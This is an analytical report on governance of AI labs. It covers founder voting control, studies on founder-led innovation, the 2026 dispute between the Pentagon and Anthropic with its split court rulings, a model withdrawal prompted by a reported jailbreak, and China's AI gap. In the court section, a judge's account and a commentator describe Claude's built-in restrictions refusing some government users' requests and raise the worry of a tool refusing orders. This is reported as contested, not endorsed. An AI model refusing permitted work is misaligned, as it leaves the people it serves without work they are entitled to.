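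Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing but had not settled on a date. Fried thinks OpenAI may ask state officials to loosen the 2025 arrangement if its structure puts investors off.

### Musk, Zuckerberg and the founders who work for others

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June. Musk holds SpaceX shares with extra votes, so he controls the lab through its parent. Investors who dislike how he runs xAI cannot vote him out, and they cannot sell their stake in xAI alone because SpaceX shares also cover its rocket and satellite businesses. At least half of xAI's twelve founders had left by the time of the takeover, but their departure did not reduce his control.

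Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta but controls more than half of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one. In a company with 100 shares, a founder who owned 13 with ten votes each would have 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%. Meta's other shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to end the arrangement, but Zuckerberg's votes have defeated them.

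Hassabis gave up this kind of power when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the lab's founders spent years negotiating for more independence until Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. He gained staff and computing power, but he was still an employee whom Google could replace. Google's own founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold about half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

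The founders of Mistral, Europe's best-known lab, have less money than the American labs and so depend more on partners. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a stake of about 11% and a seat on its strategic committee. The committee is only advisory, so the deal did not give ASML control of the company.

### What restrains a founder when the state does not?

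A board with a public mission can fail even when it has clear legal powers. Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop the brand's Israeli licensee from selling the ice cream, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months. In response, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights in Israel, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent, and later spun off its ice-cream business.

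Only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever had mission directors of this kind, according to Fried and Reiter. Three companies are too few to show that such boards always fail, and there were other reasons for Unilever's share price to fall. Fried thought Anthropic's version was more workable because investors could abolish the trust, which would make the trustees careful not to push too hard. This implies that the trust works best when it does not seriously threaten anyone. Fried was speaking in June, before the founders received their special share.

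Investors can influence a founder even when they cannot outvote him. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because Zuckerberg was spending more than $10 billion a year on virtual reality. That October the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter urging Meta to cut staff and limit this spending. Two weeks later Meta announced 11,000 redundancies. Zuckerberg needed a healthy share price to pay and keep his engineers, so the investors' complaints mattered. But he made only some of the changes they wanted, and the virtual-reality division lost even more money in 2023 and 2024.

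A private lab that needs new money every year is more exposed to pressure from its investors. Anthropic was in that position before it listed, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from shareholder pressure. Anthropic itself raised about $92 billion in the offering (existing shareholders sold the rest), so the founders can now ignore an unhappy investor for longer.

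OpenAI's staff helped Altman against his board in 2023, but employees elsewhere have also forced managers to change course. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Employees can win on a single issue while they are angry and hard to replace, but a company can reverse the decision years later. Anthropic's employees have more durable power through their Class E votes, although these cover few matters.

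Courts are part of the state, but in company disputes they usually act because a private party has sued. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth without losing control. Shareholders sued in Delaware, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. Anthropic's founders have achieved much the same thing with their special share. They arranged it before the listing, so public investors knew the terms when they bought and would find it harder to complain that the founders had taken something from them.

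Musk responded to a court defeat by moving his companies out of Delaware. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled his $56 billion pay award from Tesla, partly because its directors were too close to him. He moved SpaceX's legal home to Texas the next month, and Tesla followed in June. Delaware's supreme court restored the award in December 2025. Musk also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. The trial still forced people to testify under oath about how Altman had run the company, which no board or investor had managed to do in public.

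Dissatisfied researchers can leave for rival labs. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, later left to start their own labs. Neither adopted a mission board like OpenAI's, which they had seen fail. Customers can also switch to a competitor, so a founder who makes a bad product loses business.

But rivals do little to restrain a founder who moves too fast, and may encourage the haste. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its filing that AI systems that improve their successors are central to its business plan, and that it would lose to competitors without them. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The special share protects its founders from shareholders who might want quicker profits, but not from competition with OpenAI or Google.

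### Do founder-controlled companies innovate more?

The case for founder control is that valuable research can take longer than most investors are willing to wait. A founder who cannot be outvoted can spend money on a distant goal or turn down a quick profit. In 2006 Yahoo offered about $1 billion for Facebook, and some of Facebook's directors were inclined to accept. Zuckerberg refused, and the company later became worth more than a thousand times as much. The same freedom might let the founder of an AI lab delay a dangerous model that shareholders wanted to sell.

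The argument against founder control is that founders can also make mistakes that harm other people. If Anthropic's founders gave away the shares they have pledged and then wasted $10 billion of the company's money, they would lose less than $200 million between them. Other shareholders would bear the rest of the loss and could not remove them. People outside the company could be harmed too, and they have no vote. Giving ordinary shareholders more power would not necessarily help those people, since shareholders may want a risky model released sooner than the founders do.

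Stock returns offer some evidence in favor of founder control. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that American technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class. But returns do not measure innovation, and investors tend to accept weak voting rights only when they badly want the shares, so the companies with more than one class may have been more promising to begin with.

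*Founder CEOs and innovation* (Lee, Kim and Bae, 2020) found that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had about 31% more patents than the others if their founders were still chief executives, with frequently cited patents given more weight. The comparison probably makes founders look better than they are, because boards and investors are more likely to keep founders who succeed, and companies whose founders failed seldom join the index.

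Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) deals with this problem better. It compared companies that completed a stock-market listing with others that applied and then withdrew, using market swings just after they applied to separate the effect of listing from the quality of the company. Listing reduced the quality of a company's own patents, measured by citations, by about 40%. Listed companies lost many of their best inventors, though they also bought more technology from other firms. This fits the idea that public shareholders discourage ambitious research. But inventors may instead have left because they could finally sell their shares, in which case giving founders more votes would not have kept them.

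Other evidence suggests that managers need some outside pressure. Julian Atanassov (2013), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?*, studied American states that passed laws making takeovers harder. Companies there later produced fewer patents, and those patents received fewer citations. The laws protected all managers, most of whom were not founders, so the result does not apply directly to people like Amodei or Musk. But it casts doubt on whether protection from shareholders generally helps research.

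In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that companies with unequal votes tend to be worth more than similar companies when they list, but lose this advantage within about six to nine years. This supports letting special votes expire after a fixed period, since a founder may keep his votes after his ideas have become dated. Anthropic's rule, by contrast, could leave the founders in control for decades if they stay.

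None of these studies covers frontier labs, which often keep their best methods secret instead of patenting them. The labs' own history offers little evidence that founder control helps. Anthropic became one of the world's leading labs before its founders had any extra votes. OpenAI did so while its board could legally dismiss its chief executive, and DeepMind produced most of its best-known work after its founders had sold it to Google. All three had very patient backers, which may be what an ambitious lab needs most, regardless of who holds the votes.

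## What happens when the US government and an AI lab disagree?

In 2026 the US government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, labelled the company a risk to military supply chains and later caused it to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. Its founders kept control of the company throughout. American founders also pressured the government through donations, lobbying and public campaigns.

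### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it added a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military users some activities that it forbade to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

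These limits existed only in writing. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot read users' requests, alter the model or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law did not reassure him. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

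Hegseth said this on 24 February 2026, at a meeting where he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or spy on the government through its products. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats seem to conflict, since the first treats Anthropic as a likely saboteur and the second treats it as an essential supplier.

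Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

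Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's private customers as well as its government contracts. Suppose a software firm earns $100 million a year from the Pentagon and pays Anthropic $1 million for a tool its accountants use. The firm would have to give up the tool or risk the $100 million, even though its accounts have nothing to do with weapons.

The paperwork came afterwards, with a four-page memo on 2 March in which Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth made the designation the next day under two laws. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day. It did not receive the written determination under one of the laws until 19 March, according to Anthropic's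 appeal brief (2026).

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Competition between labs makes such threats more effective, because officials can replace a lab that refuses.

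### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March and had to use two courts because Hegseth had made his two designations under different laws. One was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other was an older defence procurement law, and Anthropic challenged that designation in California, along with the announcements by Trump and Hegseth.

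In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for protected speech, and the Fifth by not letting it respond first. Concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk appeared in the records only once the dispute became public. The punishment came one day after Amodei's statement, and in his memo Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

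The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not do this, and the government then argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin concluded that the procurement law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover Anthropic, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

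Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, explained that the ruling also covered eight other agencies but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

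Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over its use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary, and lets officials act first and give notice later in urgent cases. On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for wanting more regulation of AI.

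Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the same hearing, Katsas replied to Anthropic's lawyer that the current model mattered little because the Pentagon would soon need a completely different one. This is a better argument than Michael's original claim about switching Claude off, since Anthropic does control how it trains the next version. But it would apply equally to OpenAI or Google, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

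The judges disagreed partly because the two laws' definitions differ. The government told the appeals court in September that the designations were separate actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The judges also interpreted the facts differently. Lin noted that the refused requests came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

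The courts' views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Katsas's explanation fits the ultimatum, which was about a contract term, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else, and Hegseth had said he had other suppliers.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander would have good reason to worry about a tool that might refuse an order. The Pentagon could have dealt with this worry by ending the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

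On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Kevin Frazier argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

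The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. In three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit has reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive. These cases only modestly support the prediction, because full appeals courts turn down most such requests. The designation under the 2018 law stands until the court acts.

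Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic while the cases continued. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. News reports around that time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos.

### The June withdrawal

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that security agencies would build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to count as "covered". If it was, they could give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right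 Map for AI Oversight*).

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the version for the general public (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The models became available again on 1 July.

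The department appears to have acted because Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold for deciding that a model was too dangerous. It added that the earlier quarrel made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt Anthropic. The models returned after 19 days, which makes it less likely that officials wanted to destroy the company. A jailbreak is also dangerous in a model that is good at hacking. But without a published standard, nobody could check whether officials would have treated a rival's model the same way.

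The legal basis for the June order was doubtful too. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the law a "strained fit" for the order. A chatbot's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to something that does not yet exist is not a release. Officials might have controlled the models instead, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have allowed this.

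According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI gave way to pressure from the administration before releasing GPT-5.6, confirming on 26 June that it would first offer the model only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted.

### Is the framework voluntary?

The administration says it is, and the June order supports this view, since it does not require a lab to seek permission. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a licence without support from an existing or new statute, and that the courts would have blocked an attempt.

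Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, took the opposite view in an October 2026 article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which called the result a licensing system in practice. Officials may have no general power to refuse a release, but they can use other laws against a lab that does not cooperate. OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose two models, so it had good reason to treat a request as closer to an order. Even without a request, though, OpenAI might have chosen a cautious start for GPT-5.6 instead of releasing it to everyone at once.

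The framework's secrecy makes its limits hard to judge. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. China was more open on this narrow point because it published its draft export rules for comment, although it did not publish its travel restrictions on AI researchers.

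A licensing system might still be worth having if a model could help people attack hospitals or power grids. The James Madison Institute warns that any power to delay a release will eventually become a political tool, whatever its designers intended. Clear criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but the secret framework gives labs little of either.

The companies have since accepted further obligations under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not limited to hypothetical systems smarter than people. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire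 outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Under the accord, the White House trusts Anthropic to help improve safety across the industry, even though the Pentagon maintains that using the company's products endangers national security.

### What can founders do to the government?

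American founders try to influence who gets elected as well as persuade those in office. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then led an official campaign to cut federal spending. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump group in 2025. Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, which spends heavily against candidates who favour stricter AI rules. In February 2026, the same month it fell out with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules.

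Political access does not guarantee protection. Amodei told staff in a memo that officials disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump, but Brockman's donations did not spare OpenAI from pressure over GPT-5.6. When Musk and Trump quarrelled publicly in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies. He did not do so, and a month later the Pentagon gave xAI an agreement worth up to $200 million. Musk's rockets probably protected him more than his donations did, since the government had few other ways to reach orbit.

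Founders also advise officials directly. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis sat with Trump at a meeting of world leaders in France on 17 June 2026, five days after the order against Anthropic. Chinese founders have similar access, as Liang Wenfeng's meeting with Xi Jinping showed, but they cannot openly finance a political challenger if officials reject their advice.

Some founders want the government to have more power over them. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs. The law would let officials block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

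David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to a December 2026 Axios article, *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture means companies shaping rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller competitors. He has a point about cost, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But a waiting period would burden the leading labs most, since they are the ones with much stronger models to hold back.

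Amodei's proposal might also serve Anthropic because a law with written tests would limit officials as well as labs. The company has already suffered from officials acting without such tests. Amodei can sincerely believe that AI development needs to slow down and still prefer a predictable regulator to an angry one. His motive matters less than whether the rules would work, which critics can judge from the text of a bill.

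### Ant and Anthropic compared

Jack Ma and Dario Amodei both publicly challenged officials who had power over their companies, and both companies suffered within days.

| | Ant Group | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Listing conditions, after regulators published stricter draft lending rules | Two procurement laws on supply-chain risk; Trump's post cited no statute |
| Notice | Regulators summoned Ma the day before the suspension | A three-day ultimatum, but formal notice only after the decision |
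| Published reasons | A short exchange statement in 2020; a list of breaches with the 2023 fine | Social-media posts; a four-page memo that came out in court |
| Court review | None publicly known | One court ruled for Anthropic and another against it; rehearing request pending in November 2026 |
| Effect on the company | Lost a share sale of at least $34 billion, changed its business under supervision and paid a large fine; still unlisted | Lost Pentagon contracts and some other business; listed in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion |
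| Effect on the founder | Ma left public view for almost three months and later gave up control of Ant | Amodei faced insults and a threat of prosecution but kept his post and his votes |

The two governments' methods were similar in several ways. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing ten days after Ma's speech, and Trump and Hegseth acted one day after Amodei's statement. Both governments gave little explanation at first and left other companies to guess what was still allowed. Both also continued to work with the company they had punished. The criticism was not the only cause in either case. Chinese regulators had worried about Ant's loans for years, and the Pentagon had been arguing with Anthropic about contract terms for months. Both countries' laws also let officials decide what counts as a risk and act on their own judgement.

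Court review is a fundamental difference between the American and Chinese cases. Anthropic sued the government, and within 17 days a judge had ordered officials to stop. The case also made Michael's memo and emails public, so anyone can compare what he told colleagues with what he told Amodei. The claim that Xi personally halted Ant's listing still depends on unnamed sources, because no Chinese court made officials produce their records.

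Anthropic could also oppose the government publicly without ruining its chances in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges supported it in the D.C. Circuit, while one brief supported the Pentagon. By contrast, Alibaba thanked the Chinese authorities when they fined it in 2021.

The treatment of the founders also differs in kind. Ma lost control of his company. The American government demanded a contract term from Amodei and tried to take away his customers, but it did not try to take his company. Trump's threat of prosecution shows that an American president can try to frighten a founder personally, but to act on it, prosecutors would have needed evidence of a crime and a court willing to convict.

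The contrast is partly because China was regulating a lender whose failure could have hurt its banks, whereas the Pentagon was buying software. A government is entitled to choose its suppliers, and losing a customer is much less serious for a company than losing permission to list its shares.

The June withdrawal is a closer match for Ant's cancelled listing, because officials suddenly stopped a private company from selling something to the public and published no test that the company had failed. Courts offered little practical help against such an order. Even Anthropic's fast-moving case in California took 17 days to produce a temporary injunction and more than five months to produce a judgment, while the models withdrawn in June were back after 19 days. The main difference between the June order and the action against Ant is how long they lasted, which is a large difference but one of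 degree. Ant still had not listed six years later.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could narrow the differences in kind as well. If the ruling survives, a Secretary of War will be able to exclude an American company from military work for insisting on a limit that the Pentagon had accepted for two years. A lab that depends on defence contracts would have to be almost as careful about refusing officials as a Chinese lab. A lab that sells mainly to businesses and consumers would have more freedom, unless officials again used export controls against its models.

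## Does political risk explain why Chinese labs trail American ones?

Political risk seems to explain only a small part of the gap. The best Chinese models of 2026 were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones on public tests, and the gap narrowed in the same year that Beijing tightened its controls on AI founders. A shortage of advanced chips explains more, and American labs also have far more money. The size of the gap is uncertain, because American labs do not release some of their strongest models and Chinese labs have probably learned a good deal from the American models on sale.

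### How large is the gap?

*중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), published in a South Korean newspaper on 26 October 2026, reported that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was three points behind the best American model in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The next day Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index, and the gap grew to 12 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so Moonshot was closer to Google than Google was to Anthropic.

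The models were the same on both days, but 60% of the new index came from tests with private questions or answers. A lab can tune a model to a public test, sometimes unintentionally when the questions leak into its training data. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 tests. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The new index also contains harder tasks, so tuning may not account for the whole change.

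Kimi K3.1 Pro's results were uneven. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, beating every other model. On scientific research tasks it scored 34%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

Converting test scores into months of lag requires a common scale. The research group Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which jointly estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty. A model of ability C should score 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C−D)</sup>) on a test of difficulty D, where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. If a is 0.1 (an invented value), a model eight points stronger would score 69%. The average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026 was eight points.

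*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, applied this scale to Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, made its own estimate for DeepSeek V4 earlier in the year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match proprietary models' scores.

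| Source | Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of any country since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

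All these figures measure how long ago an American lab first reached the level that a Chinese lab has now. A Chinese lab may take longer than that to reach today's American level. Based on the trend as of July 2026, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it.

A model that is a few months old is good enough for many users. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025. Kimi K3 also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Price helps too, since DeepSeek V4 cost less than a cheap OpenAI model on five of the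 seven tests CAISI used to compare them.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Public rankings leave out models that labs have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, so comparing launch dates understates how early Anthropic reached that level. In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American labs spend longer on safety testing, which might add a month to the true gap.

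According to scaling01, Kimi K3 probably seemed to catch up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, unsure what they could legally release. The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models a month before Kimi K3 appeared. If scaling01 is right, political risk in America made the Chinese labs look better than they were.

### Is fear of the state holding Chinese labs back?

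Chinese models moved closer to American ones on public measures in 2026, even as Beijing reversed the sale of Manus and required more researchers to get approval to leave the country. If political risk were the main problem, the gap should have widened. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, estimated that Chinese models' scores fell short of American ones by 10% to 15% on average over the previous year, by 9% in May and by 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. Private tests would probably show a wider gap, and political risk might take years to affect a lab's models, so one good year does not rule it out as the main problem.

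Political risk could also have a slower effect by discouraging people from founding labs. But MiniMax was founded in late 2021, and Moonshot and DeepSeek in 2023, well after regulators stopped Ant's listing. Alibaba survived the crackdown and went on to make one of the world's most popular families of open-weight models. These examples can't show how many people the crackdown deterred from starting a lab, but enough founders went ahead to give China several labs near the frontier.

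Comparisons with other countries also fit the thesis poorly. Raschka put Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind the proprietary frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has plenty of money and chips, and its executives have not had to ask permission to travel. It may care less about open-weight models than Moonshot does. Europe has money and talent and treats its founders gently, but scaling01 leaves it out of the comparison because Europe has shown no serious interest in competing.

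Registration is a more mundane way the state could slow the labs down. It should not affect the rankings much, even though the usual wait of two to five months is about as long as the gap between Chinese and American labs, because testers abroad can use a Chinese model before it is registered.

Political risk could still do harm indirectly, by making chips, money or researchers harder to get.

### The shortage of chips

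Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules set limits on a chip's computing speed and how quickly it exchanges data with other chips, and exporters need a licence for anything above those limits. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and a year later Washington tightened the rules to cover many of those. President Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025, saying Nvidia could sell its fairly powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By June 2026, Beijing itself was blocking purchases of advanced Nvidia chips, Wang and Gewirtz reported.

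Beijing's own decision therefore caused part of the shortage. That decision hurts the labs, but it differs from the risk that worried Jack Ma's successors because it affects founders who stay out of politics as much as those who criticise regulators.

Chinese labs partly got around the American rules by renting chips abroad. A data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips and let a Chinese lab use them over the internet, without any chip entering China. *The New York Times* reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at one such centre in Johor. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route by requiring licences where overseas data centres supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips.

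Moonshot is particularly exposed to US chip curbs because it rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers, according to a Reuters report cited in Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). The company usually releases a major model about every six months. People familiar with its plans said it expected that interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In that case, its next major model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027.

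Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 would increase its average lag behind the frontier from six months to nine, assuming each new model is three months behind on release day and the frontier advances steadily. Moonshot's best model would be between three and nine months behind with a release every six months, and between three and 15 months behind with a release every 12. The gap on release day might also grow, because the lab would have less computing power for experiments.

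The rule seemed to be affecting the market within a week. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the cost of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but a person familiar with the matter said the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a much smaller model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

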